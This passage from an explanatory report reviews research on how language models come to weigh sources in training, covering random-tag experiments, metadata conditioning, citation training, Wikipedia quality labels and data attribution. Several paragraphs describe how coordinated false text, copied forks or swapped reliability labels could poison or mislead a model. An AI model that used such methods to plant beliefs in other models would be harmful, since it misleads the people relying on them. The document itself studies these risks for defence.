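| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Nothing in the text about the 20 test chatbots favoured either source, so the model must have relied on what it had learned from the other 40. In the bottom row, neither source had the better record, and 60% is close to the 50% expected by chance, given only 20 chatbots and five training runs. The 60% might also reflect a slight bias towards TechNews, whose name suits the subject, but a bias of that size couldn't produce the 92% or more in the other rows.

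The table doesn't show how confident the model was. A model that only slightly favoured TechNews would still choose it every time if it always gave its most probable answer. The experiment shows that a model can rank two sources correctly, but not that its trust in them is calibrated.

It also tested only whether the model could recall and state a chatbot's task. When the researchers tried to get the model to perform the task that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

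It is also unclear whether the model absorbed TechNews's reports more deeply, or stored both sources' reports equally well and learned to repeat TechNews's version whenever a question named no source. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the model saw the sources' records and the test chatbots in the same training run.

### Tags with no meaning of their own

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) split the training into two stages and replaced the news sources with tags. The tags were random six-character strings, chosen anew for each run, so that the model could not have already learned how reliable either one was.

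The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and wrote questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, chosen by how many readers their Wikipedia articles had. There were six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced every name with a random alias, such as xyz, and gave most dates only as a decade or century so that a birthday wouldn't identify the person. They then wrote definitions, which are one-line documents consisting of a tag, an alias and a name.

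Suppose the trusted tag is "qwerty" and the distrusted tag is "plomzx". The training data would then look like this:

| Stage | Definition | Fact in the question-and-answer documents |
|---|---|---|
| One | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| One | plomzx abc Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| Two | qwerty bgn Darwin | none |
| Two | plomzx qwe Curie | none |

In stage one, 1,000 people had a correct definition under the trusted tag, and another 1,000 had an incorrect one under the distrusted tag. "Correct" means only that the definition matched the answers elsewhere in the data. The model trained on the definitions and on five of the six questions about each person. Each definition and question was a separate document, so the model could use Cleopatra's definition to answer a question about xyz only if it had stored the connection in its parameters.

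The model did this to some extent. On the sixth question, compared with its accuracy about aliases with no definition, it was more accurate about people with a trusted definition and slightly less accurate about people with a distrusted one. It had evidently absorbed some of the false definitions too.

Stage two introduced new people under new aliases, 320 for each tag. This time the model trained only on definitions. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases defined under the trusted tag, such as bgn, than on those defined under the other tag, such as qwe. If it had relied fully on the definition of qwe as Curie, it would have answered "scientist" when asked what qwe did.

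The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. It usually requires a specially designed algorithm, but here it came from ordinary next-token training.

### Why the second stage matters

The researchers assigned people to the two tags at random, so neither group should have been easier. The test questions contained an alias but no tag, so the model couldn't use the tag to adjust its answer. The only systematic difference between the groups was the string at the start of one short training document, and that string had no meaning before stage one.

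The training objective did not reward the difference in stage two either, because the data contained no questions that the model could answer better by making more use of one tag's definitions. The model also learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. It memorised "plomzx qwe Curie" about as thoroughly as "qwerty bgn Darwin", but afterwards it was less likely to treat qwe as Curie than bgn as Darwin.

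The researchers conclude that stage one changed the model's parameters so that training on a new document had more effect on later answers if the document carried the trusted tag. The effect was just as strong, though harder to interpret, when they mixed all the data together, as pretraining does, instead of splitting the training into two stages.

### What strengthens or removes the effect

In the main experiment, the trusted tag was always right and the distrusted tag was always wrong. In a variation, the researchers made the trusted tag right for only some of its people, and the distrusted tag wrong for the same share. The model's preference for the trusted tag shrank as this share fell, and disappeared at 50%, when the tags carried no information.

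The training data included five answers about each person in these definitions, which contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. At 95%, the model still absorbed the trusted tag's few false definitions more than the distrusted tag's few true ones. When the tags were reliable enough, they influenced the model more than direct evidence about a particular definition did.

The effect was stronger in larger models. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This is probably not a general threshold, because the task depends on facts about famous people, such as that Socrates never lived in the UK, and small models have learned fewer of these facts. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a version of the task with numbers instead of famous people, a far smaller model trained from scratch also showed the effect, though weakly.

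In that version, the model saw 12 questions about each alias. When the researchers gave it more questions, its accuracy could reach 99%, but the definitions stopped making any difference. If the same holds for ordinary text, a source's reputation should matter most for facts that few other documents mention.

The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models, and with a second dataset about films and books. It appeared in an image-recognition network too, where a row of black and white squares served as the tag. In two-stage training of T5, which has a different architecture, the effect was clear with the famous people but seemed to be absent with the films and books.

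The effect also depended on batch size, the number of documents a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. It weakened as batches grew and practically vanished when one batch held nearly the whole training set. However, the model's accuracy on every kind of question fell at the same time, so large batches may simply have made it learn less. It is also unclear how this result carries over to pretraining, where a batch holds a huge number of documents but only a tiny fraction of the corpus.

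Word order in a definition could remove the effect entirely. When the alias came after the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model could hardly answer direct questions about who xyz was, whatever the tag. This is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. In an example from Berglund and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on a sentence about an invented mayor of a town failed to name the mayor when given the town and the office.

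Putting the tag at the end also removed the effect on direct questions about names and weakened it on the other questions. This is expected because a language model predicts each word from the words before it. A tag that comes after a name therefore cannot influence how the model learns to predict that name. The same would apply to a source mentioned only after the claim, including a Wikipedia footnote that survived text extraction.

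### The tag the model had never seen

One result does not fit the explanation that the model learned which tag to trust. In stage two, the researchers also included definitions under a third tag that had not appeared in stage one. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on aliases defined under this new tag than on those defined under the trusted one.

A tag that was absent from stage one beat the trusted tag, which should not have happened if stage one had taught the model to favour the trusted tag. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained the model on all the data at once, the trusted tag came out ahead again.

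The ranking of the two familiar tags is therefore better supported than the idea that a model gives extra weight to a source with a good record. In stage one, the model may mainly have learned to discount the bad tag, although that wouldn't explain why the good tag did worse than an unknown one. The distinction matters for real web crawls because most websites in them have little or no record. A model that only discounts known bad sources would absorb a new site's claims as readily as those of an established encyclopedia.

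### Gradient alignment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two main mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns a document's gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that document. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so a step that helps the model predict one document can also help it predict another if their gradients are similar.

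In the simplest form of training, a step of size η on a definition D changes the loss on a question-and-answer document Q by about

−η × (∇D · ∇Q),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the dot for the inner product, the sum of the two lists multiplied entry by entry. Take a toy model with two parameters and let the definition's gradient be (1, 2). If the question's gradient is (2, 1), the inner product is 4, and training on the definition also improves the answer. If it is (2, −1), the inner product is 0, and the definition has almost no effect on the answer.

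The hypothesis is that stage one brings the gradients of trusted definitions into line with those of the matching questions, and does this less for distrusted definitions. To test it, the researchers calculated

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Dᵢ, ∇Qᵢⱼ).

Here n is the number of definitions and k is the number of questions about each person. ∇Dᵢ is the gradient for definition i, and ∇Qᵢⱼ is the gradient for the j-th question about the same person, together with its answer. ρ measures how similar two gradients are. The main measure used was cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In the toy example, the similarity is 0.8 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

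They measured alignment for the stage-two people before the model had trained on any of those people's definitions, and it was already higher for the trusted tag.

This gradient alignment is good evidence about where the effect arises, but it is close to a restatement of the effect. If training on trusted definitions improves the answers more, the gradients of those definitions should line up better with those of the questions. It is harder to explain why stage one produces the alignment. The researchers suggest that training on small batches naturally favours parameters for which different documents have similar gradients. The batch-size results fit this idea, although accuracy fell as well.

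The squared distance between gradients fits the theory less well than the angle does, although it more directly measures how much gradients vary, which is what the theory is about. By squared distance, the gradients of the trusted definitions in stage two were no closer to those of their questions, and possibly further away. The researchers attribute this to the trusted definitions having larger gradients overall. They regard alignment as part of the mechanism and leave open what causes it.

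### Selective retrieval and the failed probes

The other proposal is that the difference arises when the model answers. In stage one, the model might store all the definitions but learn to retrieve only the trusted ones, because those help with the questions. New definitions with the same tag would be stored in a similar place in the parameters, so the model would keep retrieving them more often.

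Some evidence suggests that a model can hold two answers and choose between them. Joshi and colleagues examined the tiny model in their arithmetic experiment just before it answered, and could read off both the true and the false result, whichever author the equation belonged to. However, the author's symbol was part of the question in that experiment, whereas the model in the tag experiment would have to recall the tag from memory.

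The researchers looked for such a memory with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They used the probes while the model processed a question about an alias, to detect whether that alias had been defined and, if so, under which tag. The probes could detect neither when the definitions followed the standard order of tag, alias and name, but could detect both when the order was alias, tag and name.

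Since implicit meta-learning occurs with the standard order, the model probably doesn't first recall an alias's tag and then use or ignore the definition accordingly. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov calls selective retrieval wrong or incomplete as stated. A refined version is still possible, in which the model always retrieves from where trusted definitions are stored and gets only noise for the other aliases. But then a probe should arguably be able to detect the noise.

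A failed probe could also mean that the probe was too simple. Later work makes that a little less likely, because the same kind of probe detected the order in which a model had learned very similar data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of aliases, one after another. Probes distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including aliases not used to train the probes. With further fine-tuning, a model trained on two sets could report which set an alias came from about 80% of the time, even for aliases left out of that further fine-tuning.

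So a model can retain a trace of when it learned something, even where researchers couldn't find a trace of the source's tag. The trace was much fainter for individual documents than for aliases. The experiment included no contradictory statements, so it doesn't show whether a model gives more weight to what it learned recently. Even if a model did, this would not help it prefer newer Wikipedia revisions, because developers normally shuffle pretraining documents instead of sorting them by date.

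### Did the tags just come to mean "is" and "isn't"?

A sceptic might find none of this surprising, because after stage one the trusted tag means something like "is" and the distrusted tag means something like "isn't". On this reading, stage two teaches the model that bgn is Darwin and that qwe isn't Curie, and the model treats both statements as true.

The researchers find this reading insightful but not a full explanation. Knowing what a tag means would let a model interpret a definition in its prompt, but wouldn't by itself explain why training on the definition has a different effect on later answers. They also used the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, without any first stage. The model then absorbed the "is" statements better when tested on names, but not when tested on attributes such as where a person lived, so plain meaning seems to reproduce only part of the effect.

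*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reinterprets implicit meta-learning as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. On this view, the model works out which hypothesis about a tag best accounts for the training data. The paper's experiments extend Berglund's chatbot experiments to GPT-4o and give the idea limited support. After training on descriptions of three chatbots, GPT-4o could recognise the German-speaking one from example conversations, but it struggled to name the other two. The experiments didn't vary the reliability of any source.

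### A second team's newspapers

Li and colleagues, who also studied formal style, ran the closest thing to an independent replication. They gave Llama 2 7B conflicting biographies of invented people, each beginning with a phrase such as "According to" and the name of a made-up newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups. For some of the people, extra biographies with no named source matched the biography from one group or the other. For the rest, the model had only one biography from each group.

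When the extra biographies backed the two groups equally, the model showed almost no preference for either group's version of the remaining people. The more the extra biographies backed one group, the more the model favoured that group's version. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference kept growing until about the tenth pass over the data, so the model needed a lot of repetition to learn it.

In a second version, every biography cited the same invented publication, Global News, with a volume number. Volumes below 1,000 belonged to one group and higher volumes to the other. The model learned this distinction too, so it can evidently tell the more reliable part of a single source from the less reliable part if the text contains a usable cue.

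These experiments used a single training run, so, like Berglund's, they can't separate learning from retrieval. But they show that the basic result doesn't depend on one team's data or on meaningless strings.

### From tags to Wikipedia

Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduce their work by contrasting Wikipedia with 4chan, an anonymous forum. They acknowledge that they studied only toy datasets and that someone still needs to reproduce the effect with the data that real models train on. Follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 takes other approaches to the question and has not reproduced the effect with such data.

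Real documents don't start with a tag that is always right or always wrong. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that developers train models on a jumble of documents without information about where they came from. A model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Some developers attach a label such as the web address, but without one, a mirror of Wikipedia, a fork and a well-written hoax may all look like the same source.

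The experiments also repeated their data far more than pretraining does. In stage one, the model made 20 passes over a small collection in which about 70% of the people had a definition under one of the two tags. In a real corpus, a model may see an article once, and the documents that confirm or contradict it may be billions of tokens away.

There is some evidence that models trained on real data form internal ratings of sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, have such ratings for eight news outlets. The ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, although there were clear mismatches. The models could have learned these ratings from the outlets' records, but they could equally have learned them from what people write about the outlets.

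The biggest difficulty is that Wikipedia's reliability varies so much by subject. Suppose its claims are right 99% of the time on ordinary subjects and 60% of the time on contested ones, and that 1% of its claims are contested. Its overall reliability is 98.6%. The logarithmic rule for weighting sources gives a weight of 4.26 for 98.6% reliability and 0.41 for 60%. A model that learned one rating for everything in Wikipedia's style would therefore give contested claims about ten times the weight they should have. Because those claims are so rare, correcting their weight would hardly improve the model's predictions overall.

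This happened on a small scale in the experiment with the 95% tag, where the tag's good record carried over to its false definitions. The problem also arises outside training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which studies how models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony, describes a core limitation of rating sources as a whole, which is that a source's credibility depends on the claim. It gives models a fictional informant's record in the prompt and then varies the subject of the next claim.

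A model could avoid the problem by learning separate ratings for different subjects. The result with the volume numbers suggests this is possible, and an article's subject is a much more obvious cue than whether a number exceeds 1,000. But the model needs evidence for each rating. Plenty of documents can confirm what Wikipedia states about helium, while documents about a disputed massacre may be few, partisan or copied from Wikipedia.

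A model has to extrapolate where evidence is missing, and it may do so badly. This may be why, in the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, a model trained on no consistently truthful authors predicted that a truthful new author would be wrong about a new operator. It had apparently matched the new author to the most similar author in its training data, who was wrong about that operator.

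### When the consistent source is wrong

In all of these experiments, the models learned to trust sources that agreed with the rest of the training data. Agreement coincided with truth only because the researchers chose the rest of the data. If the unlabelled descriptions had matched BusinessNews, GPT-3 would presumably have learned to repeat BusinessNews.

Li and colleagues showed that agreement can override their model's sensible preference for newspaper-style biographies over novel-style ones. They added biographies, with nine supporting the novel-style versions for every one supporting the newspaper-style versions. The model then preferred the novel style, even for people about whom they had added no evidence. Adding equal support for both styles was enough to erase the original preference.

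The same steps could lead a model to trust an organised body of false text. If sympathetic news sites and forums repeated the captured Croatian Wikipedia's version of the Second World War, each repetition would make that edition more useful for predicting other documents. When the model then trained on a new article from the edition, about an event that nobody else had covered, it would tend to internalise the article's claims. Contradictory documents would make the edition less useful for prediction, but a small language may not have many. This goes beyond the earlier finding that consistent false rules can compete with correct ones, because here the model would tend to internalise claims that the corpus never repeats.

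Copying makes the risk worse. The extra biographies in Li's experiment restated the same invented facts in different words, and the model treated them as support. It could not distinguish nine independent confirmations from nine rewrites of one text. Rewrites may also teach a model more than exact copies do. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, it performed the described tasks at most 6% of the time, barely above an untrained model's 2%. When they used 300 paraphrases instead, it performed them 17% of the time.

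A fork could benefit in a similar way. If most of its articles repeat Wikipedia's facts, they agree with many other documents, and a model could learn to trust the fork because of what it copied. The model could then give more weight to the articles the fork has changed. Nobody has tested this with Grokipedia or any other real fork, but it follows from the same process that would teach a model to prefer Wikipedia to 4chan.

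Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that developers could use this effect against misinformation by teaching a model which sources are reliable. They also warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model, accidentally or deliberately, because so many documents appear to support them.

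## Training with the source's name attached

Common Crawl stores every page's address, but most developers remove it before training. In metadata conditioning, the model is trained on documents that each begin with the address or some other label.

### A label before the document

In the format that Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used, a Wikipedia article begins with the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org". A blank line follows, and then the article. Ordinary training minimises the sum over all positions of

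−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

With a label M in front, training minimises the sum of

−log p(xₜ | M, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The second sum still covers only the document's own tokens, so the model reads the label but isn't trained to predict it. In early tests, Gao and colleagues found that including the label in the loss made results slightly worse.

In the earlier example, encyclopedic texts and forum posts mostly gave different years for a bridge's opening. A label would let a model predict the date separately for each type of text without recognising its style, which would lower its average loss from 0.61 to 0.30.

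The loss falls by the same amount whether or not the encyclopedia has the right year. Someone who asks a chatbot about the bridge doesn't usually include a source label, so the model still has to use one of the two predictions or mix them.

### Junk data and a marker for the useful part

The first strong evidence that labels help came from invented biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) gave each imaginary person random attributes, such as a birthday, university and employer, so that they could calculate how many bits a model had stored. For example, a university picked from a list of 300 takes about 8 bits. Models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

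They then diluted the data so that only an eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other imaginary people who each appeared less than once on average. In some runs, they put a special token at the start of every useful biography. The table compares the useful knowledge stored with the amount stored after 100 exposures without junk.

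| Exposures to each useful fact | Reduction with junk, no marker | Reduction with junk and a marker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | none |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | not tested |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | not tested |

A model with 100 million parameters could store about 100 million bits from the clean data, but might store only 5 million from the diluted data, or 50 million if the diluted data included the marker. Without the marker, even ten times as many exposures did not fully make up for the junk data.

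The training data included no explanation of the marker. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to adding "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that a model can identify on its own which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

The junk in this experiment consisted of the same kind of biography as the useful data, but about people who hardly ever came up again. None of it was false, and neither part contradicted the other. The marker identified facts that would recur and were therefore worth storing. When the junk described the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm, even without a marker. By this standard, a conspiracy theory repeated across hundreds of websites would presumably count as useful. As in implicit meta-learning, a label affected how much the model learned from a document, but here the label indicated repetition, not accuracy.

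### Labels for most of training, then none

Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web pages. Their method, MeCo, places the website's domain before each document for the first 90% of training and uses no labels for the last 10%, called the cooldown. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of data without labels. Without labels, it took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

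Without the final cooldown on unlabelled documents, the average fell to 50.3%, well below ordinary training. A model trained this way has seen only labelled documents, but test questions, like most people's questions, come without a label. Mixing the unlabelled documents in throughout training gave an average of 56.4%, nearly as good as saving them for the end.

The gain was just as large when Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string. The label only has to show which documents come from the same source, so the model doesn't need to recognise the name "wikipedia.org". They suggest two explanations. The model might learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or it might better organise what it learns without distinguishing good sources from bad ones. Only the first would be a kind of trust, and their experiments don't settle which is right.

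Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA is the most relevant to trust, because its questions cover common misconceptions. Labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Training without labels on 240 billion tokens raised it to 37.8%, as did filtering the data for quality. Labels therefore helped about as much as either alternative, though each figure comes from a single training run.

A user can also put a label in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 53.6% when the prompt began with the address of a 4chan board, 54.7% with no address and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Most of the gap came from the trivia site, whose address may help because its pages resemble test questions rather than because the site is reliable. Made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com can also raise scores. These sites have no record of accuracy, so the model must be responding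 to the words in their names.

### Which labels help

Two studies from EPFL, a Swiss university, compared different kinds of labels. Both trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from educational web pages, with labels on 90% of the text throughout training. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the final score of a model trained without labels. Quality scores and topic labels brought no clear improvement.

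The quality scores came from a classifier that had learned to imitate Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page was, rounded to whole numbers. The corpus had already dropped pages that scored below 3 out of 5, so only three levels were left. In the second study, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, kept the first decimal place, and a model trained with these finer scores also matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens. These are the final averages on nine tests:

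| Label before the document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, with a decimal place | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3% |

The two studies therefore have consistent results for coarse quality scores. The second shows that rounding the scores caused the problem, rather than labelling quality itself. But "quality" here means educational value as judged by a language model, not accuracy.

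The benefits of different labels don't simply add up. A model given both the web address and the finer quality score learned faster at first, but ended up performing about the same as the model without labels. *Beyond URLs* also tested placing labels after the document and training the model to predict them. This helped with some labels, but the best of them needed 80 billion tokens to match the ordinary model.

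*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce MeCo's gain. The failure may be due to differences in the data, models or testing software. Together, the studies support the claim that web addresses speed up learning, but the best schedule for removing them is less certain.

### Short questions and long prompts

In the first EPFL study, training with web addresses helped only when the prompt contained five worked examples before the question. Without examples, the average was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training.

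An experiment with artificial languages suggests why. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. They trained small models with labels that revealed none, some or all of the five choices, then gave them the start of an unlabelled string to complete. This is how often the result was grammatical:

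| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model trained without labels has to infer the grammar from the first few tokens. A label provides that information, so a model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring it and does badly on short prompts without labels. This happened even though half the training strings in this experiment had no label. Higuchi and colleagues also found that labels reduced the average prediction loss only when the model was also given a label at the time of use.

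A short question like "When did the bridge open?" gives almost no clues about the kind of source that would answer it. The EPFL models did no worse than ordinary ones on short questions, so the harm seen in artificial languages may not carry over to real text. The concern is more serious for mirrors, because a model that relied on the address to recognise Wikipedia might be worse at recognising Wikipedia's text on another site, though nobody seems to have tested this.

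At least one large model has trained with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters from the Chinese company StepFun. Each of its training documents began with a readable label giving the content type (such as book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both the label and the text. After that, the loss covered only the text, because the developers assumed that the model had learned to use the labels. The controlled pretraining comparisons in the report's appendix concern the model's attention mechanism, so they don't show how much the labels contributed.

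### Labels that help choose between answers

Average test scores can't show what a model does when two sources disagree. The experiment that comes closest to showing this is in *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026). The researchers trained models on news articles, with or without a label giving the web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preference shifted towards the right answer in both cases.

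With 1 billion parameters, the model trained without labels did this for 6.0% of the question pairs and the model trained with labels for 7.8%. With 3 billion, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. The prompts for both models included the country, so the difference comes from training. It is small, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once. Increasing the model's size raised the percentage far more than adding labels did.

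In these questions both answers are true, each in its own country. A label that helps a model match answers to places may not help it decide that one newspaper is right and another wrong. Researchers could test this with the same design, training two models on identical text, one with labels and one without. In that text, source A would be right 90% of the time and source B 60%. They could then ask both models, without any label, about new yes-or-no claims that A affirms and B denies. As in the earlier calculation, a model with calibrated trust would give A's version a probability of 86%.

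The metadata-conditioning experiments show that source labels can speed up learning and improve recall, and that a label in the prompt can change a model's answers. They didn't measure whether labels make a model's trust in its sources better calibrated, which remains mostly untested, especially on contested claims.

### Teaching a model to name its source

Labels can also be used to teach a model to name its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 documents an ID and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. The documents contained facts about invented people, and the IDs combined the first three letters of those people's surnames. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and give the ID of the supporting document, then tested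 it on the other half.

Putting the ID once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked the ID to the whole document and not to any single fact. When the ID followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. However, repeating the ID added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A method with less overhead, which put the ID once at the end and trained the model to reproduce the rest of the document before giving the ID, also gave reasonable results.

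Real documents are harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used titles as IDs for documents from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and a collection of scientific papers. When they only added the title at the end of each passage, 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations on questions about the scientific papers were correct. They then had other models write practice questions, some asking what a named document contains and others asking for answers with the supporting titles. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6%, but required about seven times as much synthetic text as there was in the original documents.

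On questions based on Wikipedia, the model scored 20.0% even before this training on titles, and the full method raised that only to 30.9%. Wikipedia titles are easy to guess because they usually name the topic of the question. The article "Marie Curie" probably supports an answer about her, whether or not the model learned the fact there.

When a model is trained with source names attached, its citations are weaker evidence of where its knowledge came from than they appear to be. In Khalifa and colleagues' corpus, each fact belonged to only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. A real fact about Curie may appear in the Wikipedia article, in ten mirrors of it and in a biography, so a model may cite one of these after learning the fact from another. A title also doesn't identify a revision. The article on the Warsaw concentration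 camp could have the same ID before and after editors removed the false claim about gas chambers.

Still, a correct citation would let a reader or another program look up the article and check its condition. Khalifa and colleagues suggest keeping costs down by training models to cite only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This approach would not distinguish good Wikipedia articles from bad ones.

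### Labels for articles instead of websites

Articles that Wikipedia's editors have given their top grade, "featured", carry the same label, "en.wikipedia.org", as articles that a handful of partisans control. All Croatian Wikipedia articles likewise shared one domain during the years when a small group ran the site. If a model learns from domain labels to trust Wikipedia, it learns to trust all these articles equally.

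A full web address identifies the article, and in MeCo it did about as well as the domain (56.8% against 56.7%). But a model can learn that a label is reliable only if the label appears on many documents whose claims it can compare with others, so it can't learn much about an address that belongs to one article. The domain is too broad, since every Wikipedia article shares it. A quality grade or a dispute label would fall in between, because it could apply to thousands of articles.

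In the earlier calculation, a single rating for all of Wikipedia gave contested claims about ten times the weight they should have had. If a label separated those claims from the rest, a model could in principle learn the right weights, 0.41 for contested claims and 4.60 for the others.

Most of what developers would need for such labels already exists:

- Grades for whole articles. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (2024) describes a model that predicts article quality in many language editions, which its developers checked against the grades of English and French editors.
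- Warnings about single sentences. *WikiSQE* (2023) collects sentences that editors had tagged for problems, under 153 different labels.
- Signs in the edit history. Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia*, looked for edits that, for example, added a missing citation, and used the earlier version of the sentence as an example of one that needed it. Classifiers trained on these examples did better than those trained on labels from paid crowdworkers.

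No published experiment seems to have placed any of these labels before Wikipedia articles in pretraining. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) found that nearly all Wikipedia datasets for language models included every article regardless of quality, and the recipes for Olmo 3 and Soofi S don't mention grades. The top grades alone would cover very little text, since Asthana and colleagues put the share of high-quality articles at 0.6%. The EPFL results also suggest that a few broad grades might not speed up learning, but they could still help models learn which sources to trust, which those tests didn't measure.

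A model that relies on reliability labels can be misled by false ones. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) studies labels that a fact-checking model sees next to its evidence, and assumes that an attacker can change them. The researchers swap "high" and "low" reliability labels without altering the evidence, and train models to change their verdicts less often after a swap. Their method reduced verdict changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings. But a model that never changed its verdict would be ignoring reliability altogether, and a model with calibrated trust should sometimes change its verdict when it learns that the source it considered more reliable is actually less reliable.

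Wikipedia's own labels could also be wrong without any outside attack. The editors who write an article belong to the community that grades it, so the group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia could have given its own articles high grades. A dispute label based on the edit history would also have missed many of those articles, because few editors were left to dispute them.

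## How Wikipedia's coverage shows up in models' answers on contested topics

If a model learns from Wikipedia in training, particular Wikipedia passages should influence its answers, but this influence is hard to identify. For example, a model that describes how a supermarket broke a promise about caged hens may have learned this from the supermarket's Wikipedia article, the newspaper report that the article cites, or both.

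### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Data attribution methods estimate which training documents influenced a given output. The most direct method would be to train a model twice, once with a document and once without, and compare the answers. If the model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened only when the document is included, the document influenced that answer. Doing this for each of the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus would be too expensive.

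The direct method would also give misleading results when a text exists in many copies. If the corpus contains the Wikipedia article on the bridge and ten mirrors of it, removing any one of them leaves ten, so the model would probably still answer 1931. Each copy would appear to have almost no influence, even if together they were the only reason for the answer.

Practical methods approximate a document's influence on an answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which compares gradients. A document scores highly if adjusting the model to predict that document better would also make the answer more probable. Other methods look for similar text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are closest to those of the output.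 Its developers call this a proxy for influence and don't present it as a causal account.

The passages that most influence a model's answer often don't state it. TrackStar's developers found that an older search method, which matches words, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that contained a given fact, but those passages weren't necessarily the ones that most affected the model's prediction. The mismatch shrank as models grew and trained on more text.

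### 125 edits about animal welfare

Brazilek and colleagues used these methods to study whether a real editing campaign influences how language models handle animal welfare. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of advocates, had made 125 edits to 115 pages, including articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians.

They first ran TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each of 36 sections about animal welfare from the edited pages with another section of the same article, such as the company's history. TrackStar ranked all 72 sections for each of 80 questions about animal welfare. The edited sections took 68% of the top five places, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, the edited sections took only 52%. This makes it unlikely that they scored well just because they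 were longer or better written.

But TrackStar ranked only the 72 sections that the researchers supplied. It can score any text against a finished model, including text the model wasn't trained on, so the ranking doesn't show that the edits influenced Llama's original training. A section about a supermarket's hens is also more relevant to a question about hens than a section about the supermarket's history, so a simple keyword search might have produced much the same result.

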